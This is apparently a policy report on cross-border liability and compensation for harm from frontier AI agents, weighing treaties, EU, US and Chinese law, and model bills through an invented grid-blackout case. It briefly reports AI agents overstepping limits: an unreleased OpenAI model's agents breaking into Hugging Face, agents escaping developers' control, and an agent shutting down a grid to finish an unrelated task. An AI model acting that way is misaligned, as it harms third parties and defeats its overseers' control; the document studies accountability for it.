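Open-weight models are now close enough to the frontier for this to matter. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained the most serious form of control, which the best closed models achieved on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen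 a smaller difference. Closed models have improved since then, and in late 2026 the best open-weight models remain some months behind.

Members could require any cloud company or deployer that runs an unlisted open-weight model to carry the insurance and pay the levy. This would reach banks and power companies but not a criminal with his own computers. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests offering developers free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage them to cooperate. These are modest incentives, and a developer that expected to take on a large liability in return would probably decline them.

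Tighter limits would meet resistance inside member countries. When reports spread in July 2026 that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a trade group writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked for safeguards on how models are used rather than on their publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have.

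Remote access is easier to control, at least for businesses. An employee in D can hide her location and use an unlisted model on a server in A, but her company would have trouble hiding a large contract or running its payment system that way. Some individuals would evade the controls, but that matters less for a compensation scheme than for an arms control treaty.

A more serious gap is that the harmful agent may have no customers in D. If C has joined, the deployer can't lawfully build its agent on an unlisted model, and if B has joined, the cloud company can't host one. But if only D and E have joined, a firm in C can run the agent on computers in B and cause blackouts in D and E without anyone breaking a condition. D and E should therefore try hardest to recruit countries with many deployers and data centres, even if those countries expect to have few victims.

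### A developer with no foreign customers

OpenAI's unreleased research model had no customers when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A convention could cover a similar case by applying the conditions to the company rather than to each model it sells. To sell any model in D, a developer would have to insure all its models, including those it was still testing. This would not affect a developer that sells only in A.

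Caputo, Trager and colleagues proposed that a planned British law cover foreign developers whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The test doesn't depend on sales, so it could include the developer that sells only at home. They meant this provision as a backstop for emergencies. Britain would normally rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and, in part, on hoped-for influence abroad, a "London Effect". A similar clause in D would give the factory owner a law to sue under, but she would have nothing to collect if the developer owned nothing outside A.

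Restricting the supply of chips might offer more leverage than restricting developers' sales. Trager and colleagues propose denying chips to uncertified countries, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Belfield for a treaty on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a reward for participating states. After an American-led project had trained its models on the newest chips, it could sell or transfer the chips to licensed bodies in those states. In both cases, much of the leverage would belong to the United States, so it would not help against an American developer.

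Even the United States and China depend on Taiwanese chip factories and foreign lithography machines, the most advanced of which come from the Netherlands. These suppliers could in theory refuse to serve uninsured developers, but they seem unlikely to risk losing their largest customers and provoking a confrontation with Washington or Beijing to enforce an insurance requirement.

Cloud companies could also refuse to serve unlicensed developers, as several safety proposals recommend. This condition would be useful in B, but only about 10% of frontier computing power is outside the United States and China, too little to put much pressure on a developer that owns its own data centres. If such a developer caused harm, D and E would have only a claim against A for failing to supervise the company and the convention's fund, which would be limited to what other developers had paid in.

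## Could national liability law do the job without a treaty?

A country with a large market can reach foreign developers without a treaty. If Europeans can make the developer in A pay for harm in Europe, the developer has a reason to make its model safer. The same model also runs in D and E, so people there could benefit too. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU rules through trade the "Brussels effect."

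Suppose that 60% of the blackouts the model might cause would hit countries whose courts can collect the developer's full $10 billion. At the same 0.1% yearly risk as before, the developer expects to lose $6 million a year instead of $10 million. It would pay $5 million a year for a precaution that removes the risk, and people in the other countries would benefit for free. If the precaution cost $8 million a year, the developer would buy it only if it were liable everywhere.

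The argument works best for precautions that developers build into a model during training. Other precautions, such as paying staff to watch for misbehaving agents, are easy to limit to certain markets. If $2 million of the $5 million were spent on watching customers in countries that can't collect damages, the developer could save that money by leaving those countries unprotected.

### How the EU reaches foreign developers

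The European Union's Product Liability Directive, whose rules on evidence came up earlier, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from:

- the importer that put the product on the EU market
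- the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for it
- a company that stores and ships the product, if there is no importer or representative in the EU

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets victims hold a foreign manufacturer's importer or EU representative liable, so that they have an "enforceable claim". For AI, the representative matters most, because a developer that sells directly over the internet may have no importer. The AI Act already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint an EU representative, who would probably be liable under the directive too. But the directive doesn't require insurance, and the representative could be a small firm with almost no money.

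Some of the rules are tougher on developers than the liability treaties are. The directive forbids caps on liability, whereas the law it replaces let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. A developer also remains fully liable to the victim if a criminal exploits a weakness that made its product defective.

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The old law covers only products from before that date, so anything released on 9 December would have fallen under neither. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". Models already on the market stay under the old law, which doesn't mention software, but an update that changes a model's risks enough counts as a new release.

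Each EU country must write the directive into its own law. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Victims generally can't enforce a directive against a company until their country has adopted it, so they might have to rely on older law or sue their government for the delay.

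### The losses it leaves out

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. This excludes the factory owner's machinery and the shopkeeper's lost sales. Privacy violations and discrimination alone don't give rise to a claim either.

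If D were in the EU, the people covered would include a patient whose home breathing machine stopped and a family whose freezer broke. Suppose losses like these make up $3 billion of the $50 billion. If all the countries that can collect had only the EU's rules, the developer would expect to lose $1.8 million a year instead of $6 million, so it would no longer buy the $5 million precaution. Claims under ordinary negligence law might make up the difference, but the victims would have to prove carelessness.

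The directive also exempts a developer from liability if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available while it still controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This defence could excuse a lot of strange AI behaviour. But the directive's introduction says that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile the two. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated by the law firm Covington in August 2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands and at least seven other countries planned to keep the defence, while Finland's draft left it out.

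Another defence protects a manufacturer that never put its product on the EU market or into commercial use there. The directive would probably not cover a research model tested only in the United States, even if its agents escaped and hurt people in Europe.

### Would a blackout count as damage from a defective product?

Suppose D is in the EU and the family with the broken freezer makes a claim. They never bought the agent, but the directive protects bystanders as well as customers. They would have to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. An agent that shuts down a power grid to finish an unrelated task would probably fail that test.

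The harder question is whether the damage is too indirect. The directive leaves it to national law whether people can claim for harm that results from harm to someone else. The developer could argue that the grid company was the direct victim and the family only an indirect one. The family could reply that the agent switched the grid off without damaging it, so their freezer was the first thing it damaged. Courts in different countries could reasonably disagree.

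Suing the grid company over a blackout would be difficult too, because it is hard to call electricity defective if it never arrived. Electricity is a product under the directive, and in 2014 Germany's highest civil court held a grid operator liable under the old law, but that case concerned a surge that damaged household appliances.

Because the firm in C built the agent, the directive treats that firm as the manufacturer and the developer's model as a component. If the model was defective, the family could claim the full amount from either company. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the firm in C had given the agent access to the grid's controls. The family could then claim only from the small firm or its representative.

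If the firm in C had never offered the agent in the EU, the directive might not cover the agent. The family could argue instead that the model was the defective product, since the developer sells it in the EU. The developer would answer that it had supplied this copy to a customer elsewhere. The directive's definitions fit physical goods better than a model that serves the whole world from one data centre.

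### The directive the EU dropped

The AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap, because it covered businesses and any type of loss that national law compensates. The factory owner could therefore have used the directive's presumption in a negligence claim. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

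The OpenAI break-ins revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Uuk said that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law that leave the public and European businesses exposed to companies' experiments. But Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from autonomous agents.

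Virkkunen has a reasonable argument if the aim is prevention. The Commission can now fine developers, and it has already questioned some about their safety practices. But a fine under the AI Act doesn't go to the victims, so the factory owner would still need another law to recover the cost of replacing her machines.

### What American and Chinese law add

California's suit against OpenAI shows how quickly existing law can be used. The state sued about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, under general laws already in force. It argued that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case, in which a model writes a computer worm that escapes from a company's test environment and damages machines worldwide. They thought the company could be liable for carelessness.

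California alleges a public nuisance, which is an interference with something the community shares, such as public safety. A court can order whoever caused the nuisance to remove the danger. In an earlier Californian case, three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to deal with lead paint in homes. If a court ordered OpenAI to contain its agents better, people in every country would be safer. California's courts could enforce the order directly because the company is based there. But civil penalties go to the government, and anyone who wants compensation for a past loss generally has to bring a separate case.

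Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a final judgment in a liability case can take years or even decades, and that most claims settle first, so judges have few chances to clarify the law. The fifty US states could also differ on when a developer is liable for misuse by others.

Congress could set one rule for the whole country. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The invented blackout fits that description well. But only one Republican backs the draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. American courts also presume that federal laws apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the draft would need to state whether someone harmed in D could sue.

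China's Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on AI and civil liability on 7 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*, reports that they apply existing law, including the Civil Code, to deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by chatbots. They protect people's image, voice and reputation. Harms of this kind are much more common than blackouts, but the guidance, as Mills describes it, gives the factory owner little help.

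China may also require more proof from claimants than the EU does. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. If other Chinese courts agree, a company could be liable for the same model without fault in Germany but only for carelessness in China.

The table shows what each set of rules would offer if the blackout happened in that market.

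| Rules | What a victim must prove | Factory owner's machinery | Shopkeeper's lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect that caused the damage | Not covered | Not covered |
| Negligence law in EU countries | Carelessness that caused the damage | Covered | Depends on the country |
| American negligence law | Carelessness that caused the damage | Covered | Usually not covered |
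| California's suit | Nothing, because the state brings the case | No damages | No damages |
| SAFE AI Act draft | An unintended action by the model | Depends on the final wording | Depends on the final wording |
| Chinese Civil Code | Carelessness, or a defect if the model is a product | Covered | Uncertain |

### What victims in D and E would get

Suppose D and E are small countries outside all of these markets. Their people benefit from any precautions the developer takes to avoid lawsuits elsewhere, but those precautions don't help them after an accident.

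The directive promises compensation to "any natural person", so a tourist from D who was hurt in Germany could use it. But for a blackout in D, an EU court would normally apply D's law, so a family there couldn't get the directive's protection just by suing the developer's European subsidiary. Chinese law is more generous in this respect, because it lets victims of defective products choose the law of the manufacturer's main place of business. They would still have to persuade a Chinese court that the model was a product.

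The EU has recently become less willing to guarantee claims by people harmed abroad. Its law on human rights in supply chains required member states to make companies liable to victims, but a 2026 revision removed that requirement, according to Rühl's *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (2026). Rühl argues that member states should provide for liability anyway and ensure that victims can sue in European courts. If the EU won't require liability for harm in its own companies' supply chains, it is unlikely to do more for people harmed by an American developer in D.

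Even in a large market, victims can collect only what the courts can seize. If D were in the EU and the developer kept $1 billion there, the people with the $3 billion of covered losses could collect at most 33 cents per dollar from it, or less if businesses suing for negligence took a share. A developer that wanted to keep its European customers would have a strong reason to pay more, because courts could seize its future income there. A developer that was bankrupt or ready to leave the market would not have that reason, and no industry fund would cover the shortfall.

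National laws can also conflict. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official permission to give a foreign court data stored in China. If a German court ordered a Chinese developer to disclose its safety tests and the Chinese authorities refused permission, the developer would have to break Chinese law or let the court presume that its model was defective.

Countries find it hard to keep their rules aligned even when they have agreed to. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is supposed to produce nearly identical law across the EU, yet Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test for when a court should help a victim who can't prove her case. Danish courts could order defendants to compile new documents, while Finnish courts could only control how defendants present existing evidence. Faegre Drinker warns in *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*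 (2026) that such differences may lead claimants to seek out the most favourable court.

### Faster than a treaty, but unequal

Speed is the best argument for relying on national law. The EU took about four years to go from a proposal to rules that apply, far less than the revised nuclear treaties took, and California didn't need a new law. National courts also have the most power where developers keep their money, and a treaty without the United States or China couldn't match that power.

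For people in the largest markets, national law could do much of what a treaty would do, especially if the EU extended its rules to businesses and required insurance. It does far less for D and E. If the same AI agent ruined two families' freezers, the family in Germany might get a new freezer while the family in D got nothing.

D would also rely on laws its people had no part in writing. The EU directive covers damage to homes but not to factories, so a developer has more reason to prevent damage to homes, and the model it sells in D would reflect that. American protection could change with the government in Washington. Mills reports that the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's case against OpenAI is less exposed to such a challenge because it rests on general laws, but a state law written specifically for AI liability could be a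 target.

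## Would the states that matter agree to it?

A treaty would protect people in D against A's developer only if D's government persuaded A to sign. Governments have said a lot about AI rules but very little about an AI liability convention, so predictions of their response rest mostly on how they have behaved in other negotiations.

### What happened in Strasbourg

The best evidence is the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which took about two years. Hoxtell interviewed participants and found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote.

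Negotiators disagreed most sharply about private companies. The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let states exempt them. American negotiators would accept binding rules only for governments and companies working on their behalf, partly because Congress had passed no broader law. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position, which prevailed. The Commission secured only a requirement that each state declare, when it ratifies, how it will deal with other companies.

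The Americans wanted the convention to cover national security, arguing that countries such as China should not be able to join while exempting their security services. EU governments treat security as a national matter and would not give way, so the convention leaves it out.

Each side therefore kept the treaty away from its most sensitive subject. These were mostly friendly governments discussing broad principles, with no compensation at stake. A liability convention would ask the United States to accept the binding duties on private developers that it refused then, and would add compensation payments. If Congress passed one of the liability bills now before it, American negotiators would at least have more authority to agree.

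Ratification has been slow even for this modest text. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but no other ratifications. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, three of the four ratifications the convention still needs must come from members.

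The EU and Norway, neither of which has much of a frontier AI industry to protect, have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to private companies.

### What each group would gain and lose

The United States would probably refuse a liability convention today. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify even the Council of Europe's convention.

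American companies could still gain from a treaty. Oweke notes that the White House wants federal legislation in place of differing state laws, and a treaty could similarly put many foreign lawsuits under one set of rules. American nuclear suppliers supported the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage because channelling liability to plant operators would protect them from claims abroad. An AI treaty that channelled liability to developers would protect cloud companies in the same way, while developers would want a cap on their liability. This is an inference about American interests, and no administration has made this argument for an AI treaty.

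China speaks more favorably of international rules. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could threaten human survival. Qing Yuan describes how criminals used AI to automate attacks on city water and power systems in 2026, and how investigators had to trace the sources through several countries, and argues that no state can manage such risks alone.

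But the essay also defends each country's right to choose how it regulates AI, and does not mention compensating victims. China Daily's opinion piece *Superintelligence development* (2026) likewise argues that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, which is not the same as a duty to pay. China also has a particular reason to be wary of a treaty that makes the original developer pay. Qing Yuan reports that a single flaw in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, so they could face a large share of the claims.

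Among the large markets with fewer frontier developers, the EU looks the most willing, since it fought in the Strasbourg negotiations to cover companies. Its support for liability has limits, as the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive showed. A treaty that capped liability would also clash with the EU's product liability law, which forbids caps. That law already makes an exception for nuclear accidents covered by treaties, so the EU could make another for AI.

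Britain and Japan have many potential victims but sided with Washington. They may value American investment and access to American models more than a right to compensation, but this is a guess. India took no part in the Strasbourg talks, and Oweke describes its 2025 AI guidelines as non-binding, but its history suggests it might support liability rules. After Bhopal, India was unwilling to exempt foreign suppliers entirely from liability, and its 2010 nuclear liability law let operators recover money from them.

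States that mostly import AI have the most to gain from compensation. Oweke, who negotiated for many of them at the UN, calls AI a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many". He says most governments are mainly concerned with accountability when a system comes into use, because they have little influence over how companies build it. A treaty that made local deployers liable would disappoint them because their own small firms would pay for mistakes made abroad. They also want computing power and training, and might accept weaker liability rules in return.

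Business representatives in Strasbourg, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, wanted a narrow definition of AI and responsibilities that varied with a company's role. Hoxtell found that their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, once they could see that the treaty would create no direct duties for them. They would certainly return to negotiate a liability convention. Developers would ask for a cap on liability and a single court. Insurers would gain customers from compulsory cover, but would probably resist any rule that stopped them excluding infrastructure failures.

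### Why A needs something in return

Suppose a treaty would make A's developer, insurers and taxpayers pay an average of $12 million a year to victims in D and E. The developer would also spend $3 million a year on extra precautions, which would prevent $8 million a year in accident losses in D and E. In total, A would lose $15 million a year, and D and E would gain $20 million.

A may still join if it gets enough in return. Let P be what A's side pays to foreign victims and C the cost of its precautions. Let R be what A's own victims receive from foreign developers, S the losses A avoids because those developers take more care, and B any other benefits. A gains from joining if:

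**R + S + B > P + C**

The table shows six possible deals. The figures are invented yearly averages in millions of dollars and are separate from those in the earlier examples. In the last three deals, a second host state, H, has developers as dangerous as A's.

| Deal | A pays (P + C) | A gains (R + S + B) | A's balance | D and E's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, with nothing in return | 15 | 0 | −15 | +20 |
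| Adds market access and uniform rules | 15 | 10 | −5 | +18 |
| Also halves the compensation through a lower cap | 9 | 10 | +1 | +12 |
| H joins, and the hosts have a little to fear from each other | 20 | 9 | −11 | +40 |
| H joins, and the hosts have a lot to fear from each other | 35 | 36 | +1 | +40 |
| A and H agree on safety without compensation, with a lot to fear | 3 | 16 | +13 | +16 |

With one host, A joins only after D and E give up nearly half of what they wanted. They could instead pay A $16 million a year to join and still come out $4 million ahead, but few parliaments would vote to pay a foreign country so that its companies would compensate their citizens.

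When both states are hosts, their fear of each other's systems can replace those concessions. In the fifth deal, A expects to pay H's victims $20 million a year and to receive the same amount for its own victims, so the compensation cancels out. A changes its mind because more careful developers in H save it $16 million a year in accident losses. Both states must have something to fear, because if A's systems posed no risk to H, H would pay $35 million and gain nothing.

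The drafters therefore face conflicting demands. A low cap on liability may persuade a single host to sign, and the third deal assumes that the cap doesn't make the developer any less careful. But if two hosts fear each other, each wants liability high enough to change how the other's developers behave.

The last deal is the biggest obstacle. Once A and H are frightened enough to cooperate, they do better by agreeing on safety between themselves and leaving out compensation. D and E still benefit from fewer accidents, but their victims get nothing. To persuade the hosts to include compensation, D and E would have to offer other benefits worth more than $12 million a year, such as market access, or threaten to withhold access the hosts already have.

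### Do the United States and China fear each other's systems?

There is some evidence of friction between China and the United States over AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on Qiushi's website, blamed an American approach that puts the market first and pays too little attention to safety. The same month, officials in Washington were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models.

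The two governments have since moved towards something like the last deal in the table. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

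Military AI is a poor starting point for a liability treaty, because such treaties usually excuse war damage and often exclude military activity altogether. Commercial AI agents that escape their developers' control would be a better one, because American and Chinese companies would both want compensation from a developer in the other country whose agents caused them losses.

Qing Yuan's essay may also be less significant than it seems. The China specialist Matt Sheehan says no Chinese publication of such standing has used stronger words about existential risk. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

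### Could the United Nations host the talks?

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every country, but it can't negotiate a treaty. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as an annual two-day meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange ideas. Its organisers scheduled the first session for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for May 2027, and the UN gave it no new money from the UN regular budget.

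The case for using the UN is that many countries have no say elsewhere. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries take no part in existing international AI initiatives and that more than 150 have no major AI computing hub. They want the Dialogue to produce a "roadmap" with six annexes on topics such as testing frontier models and access to computing power. None of the annexes deals with liability or compensation.

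Oweke thinks the UN could at least broker agreements on cross-border problems, and at most help spread enforceable rules. A scientific panel that reports to the Dialogue could also help by giving negotiators shared estimates of risk. In its first assessment, in July 2026, the panel warned that rapid, unregulated deployment carries enormous risks, according to a Chinese commentary translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. The General Assembly would still have to set up a separate negotiation.

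A larger forum may also produce a weaker text. One of Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that after the Council of Europe agreed a strong cybercrime treaty, states that disliked it started a softer one at the UN. China prefers UN forums and has backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Qing Yuan suggests building trust through less sensitive work first, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. Under that approach, states would take up liability for a $50 billion blackout very late.

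### Does rivalry rule out a treaty?

Tran sees an arms race in AI as one of the main barriers to binding liability rules. A government that thinks it is in a race won't want to impose costs on its own developers or let foreign courts examine their secrets. The recent thaw is also fragile, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect new American limits on AI chips to test it.

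The Cold War suggests that rivalry need not prevent states from agreeing to a liability convention. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, which makes states liable without fault for damage on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

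That bargain looks like the fifth deal in the table, because each power's satellites could fall on the other. It was also cheap, since few people expected large claims, and no private industry lobbied against it because governments ran nearly all the launches. An AI treaty would cost far more, and powerful companies would oppose it. Rivalry therefore makes a treaty between the United States and China unlikely in the next few years, but not impossible.

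### Would a serious accident change their minds?

Tran thinks a sudden disaster could open a "narrow but consequential window" for binding rules, though it would also tempt each government to act alone. Earlier accidents support both predictions.

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and its oil polluted British and French beaches. States adopted the first oil spill liability convention in November 1969, although it did not take effect until 1975. That convention is the most encouraging precedent for an AI liability convention. Shipping states already had a maritime liability system to adapt, and the victims included two powerful countries.

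After Chernobyl in April 1986, governments agreed to share information much faster than they agreed to pay more. They adopted treaties on early warning and emergency help within five months, but took until 1997 to revise the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability, and the revision came into force in 2003.

The United States responded to the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska with a national law instead of an international agreement. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill, and the country still doesn't belong to the international oil compensation funds.

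The effect of an AI accident would depend on whose model caused it and who suffered. If an American model blacked out an American city, Congress would probably write an American law. If it blacked out D and E, they would get sympathy and perhaps a one-off payment. An accident that crossed between the United States and China would do the most to create the mutual fear that a treaty needs, but it could also end in accusations of sabotage, so trustworthy investigators would matter a great deal in the first few weeks.

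A serious accident would most likely lead to a quick agreement on warnings and investigation, with liability following years later, if at all. D and E could improve their chances by having a draft ready. They would also have to push for compensation before the hosts settled on safety measures alone, because they would have less to bargain with afterwards.

### When should the treaty take effect?

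A treaty that takes effect after a fixed number of ratifications could do so without any major developer's home state, as the Council of Europe's convention may. If that happened with a liability treaty, its compensation fund could have no money.

Drafters could instead name the states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44, and it has never come into force because several of them have not ratified it. If an AI treaty named the United States and China, either could block it indefinitely.

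A better rule for entry into force would require a minimum share of the industry as well as a minimum number of states. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that together used at least two-thirds of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, and it met this test in under two years. The supplementary nuclear convention needed only five states, but they had to have a large combined reactor capacity. It took almost 18 years to come into force, in 2015, after Japan joined.

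An AI treaty could take effect once its members held a set share of frontier computing power. The United States and China hold about 90% between them, so any threshold above 10% would require at least one of them to join. Suppose one host has 70%, the other 20% and everyone else 10%. A threshold of 25% would let the treaty start with either host, while a threshold of 50% would give the larger one a veto. The lower threshold is safer for D and E, and once one host had joined, the other would face pressure to follow. The treaty would need an agreed way to measure computing power, since a host could understate its own to delay the start.

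Even before a host state joins, members could collect money from foreign developers that want to sell to them, so the treaty could start in two stages. Once, say, ten states had ratified, the rules on courts, evidence, insurance and market access would apply among them, along with the levy on sales in their countries. The liability cap and the states' shared contributions would start only when members held 25% of frontier computing power. Developers would have no cap until at least one host had joined, which would give them a reason to lobby for ratification.

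## Would model laws or non-binding principles work better?

Since the United States and China are unlikely to sign a liability treaty in the next few years, governments and companies could try alternatives that don't need ratification:

- A model law is a draft statute. It changes nothing until a legislature enacts it, often with changes, and then it binds people in that country like any other law.
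- Principles are mainly for judges, who may cite them when no statute settles a case.
- Guidelines from an international body advise governments on what a law should contain, and work only if parliaments follow the advice.
- An industry agreement is a contract in which companies promise to pay victims. It binds the companies that sign, whatever their governments think of treaties.

Model laws, principles and guidelines are all soft law, which states may follow but don't have to.

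### A promise from the industry

The best-known promise of this kind came after the Torrey Canyon spill, when seven oil companies drew up the Tanker Owners' Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). It took effect in October 1969, almost six years before the first oil spill liability convention did. It initially covered only governments' clean-up costs, up to $10 million a spill, but later versions covered private victims too. The scheme eventually included most of the world's tankers, partly because oil companies required membership when they hired ships. The industry ended it in 1997, once the treaties had been widely adopted.

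Frontier developers could do something similar. If six of them, including the one in A, each promised $1 billion towards any member's accident, the blackout's victims would get $6 billion without a court having to seize anything. With the $2.9 billion from a treaty that A had not joined, they would get about 18 cents per dollar of loss, instead of 6 cents from the treaty alone.

The agreement could also help with enforcement. If the developers offered in advance to arbitrate with any victim, the factory owner could accept by filing a claim. She could then ask courts in A to enforce any award she won under the 1958 arbitration treaty. The United States and China apply that treaty only to commercial disputes, so a developer might argue that her claim doesn't qualify.

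The main drawback is that developers would write the terms. They could exclude lost sales or criminal misuse, or require victims to give up their right to sue. The most reckless developer might never sign, and others could leave. Large customers and cloud companies could press developers to join by refusing to deal with non-members. Several of the biggest cloud companies also develop models, but the oil companies that put similar pressure on tanker owners also owned tankers themselves.

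### Two model bills for American states

Two Future of Life Institute model bills from July 2026 take different approaches to AI liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, while the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would bring frontier models under ordinary product liability law.

| | Catastrophe bill | Product bill |
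|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Only frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and also control a frontier model | Frontier developers (either condition is enough), distributors and deployers |
| Harm that triggers liability | At least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion of property damage | Harm that a defective frontier model causes, with no minimum size |
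| Standard of liability | Strict, without proof of a defect. Each frontier developer that contributed to the model owes the full amount | The model was defective. Each company whose conduct was a direct enough cause owes the full amount |
| Defences | The developer's contribution was too remote. The model's autonomy is no excuse | Someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee, and this caused the harm. Autonomy is no excuse |
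| Misuse | No express exception. For published models, a special rule covers reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release | Poor safeguards against foreseeable misuse help to show a defect |
| Insurance | No requirement | No requirement |

The blackout would trigger the catastrophe bill because it disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer in A would be strictly liable, while the bill would exempt the deployer in C and the cloud company in B. Victims could still sue both exempt companies under ordinary law, so the bill would channel liability less completely than the nuclear treaties do. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies reimburse the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use such contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix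 the model.

Under the product bill, the factory owner would have to prove a defect, but she could also sue the deployer. The court would consider whether people could realistically have stopped the agent in time, so an emergency switch that nobody could reach before the grid failed wouldn't by itself clear the developer. Meeting a regulation or industry standard would not be a complete defence. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and the court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

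The Future of Life Institute cites help with making a biological weapon as an example of catastrophic harm, so it clearly wants developers to pay for some misuse. The catastrophe bill has no exception for war or crime. But it is unclear whether the bill's special rule for published models replaces the general one. If it does, a developer could reduce its liability by giving its model away, because it would no longer owe anything for unforeseeable harm or for harm after five years.

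Neither bill limits compensation, but neither requires developers to set money aside. Under the catastrophe bill alone, victims in the invented case would therefore receive at most the developer's $10 billion, or 20 cents per dollar of losses. It is also unclear whether the shopkeeper could claim for lost sales.

### Using the bills between countries

The US Constitution generally requires each state's courts to enforce other states' money judgments. If two states enacted the catastrophe bill, a victim who won in one could collect in the other. If countries A and D enacted it, the factory owner would still depend on A's ordinary rules about foreign judgments.

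The text would need other changes too:

- The catastrophe bill relies on a category from the common law, the judge-made law of countries such as the United States and Britain. A country with a different legal tradition would need to write the strict liability rule out in full.
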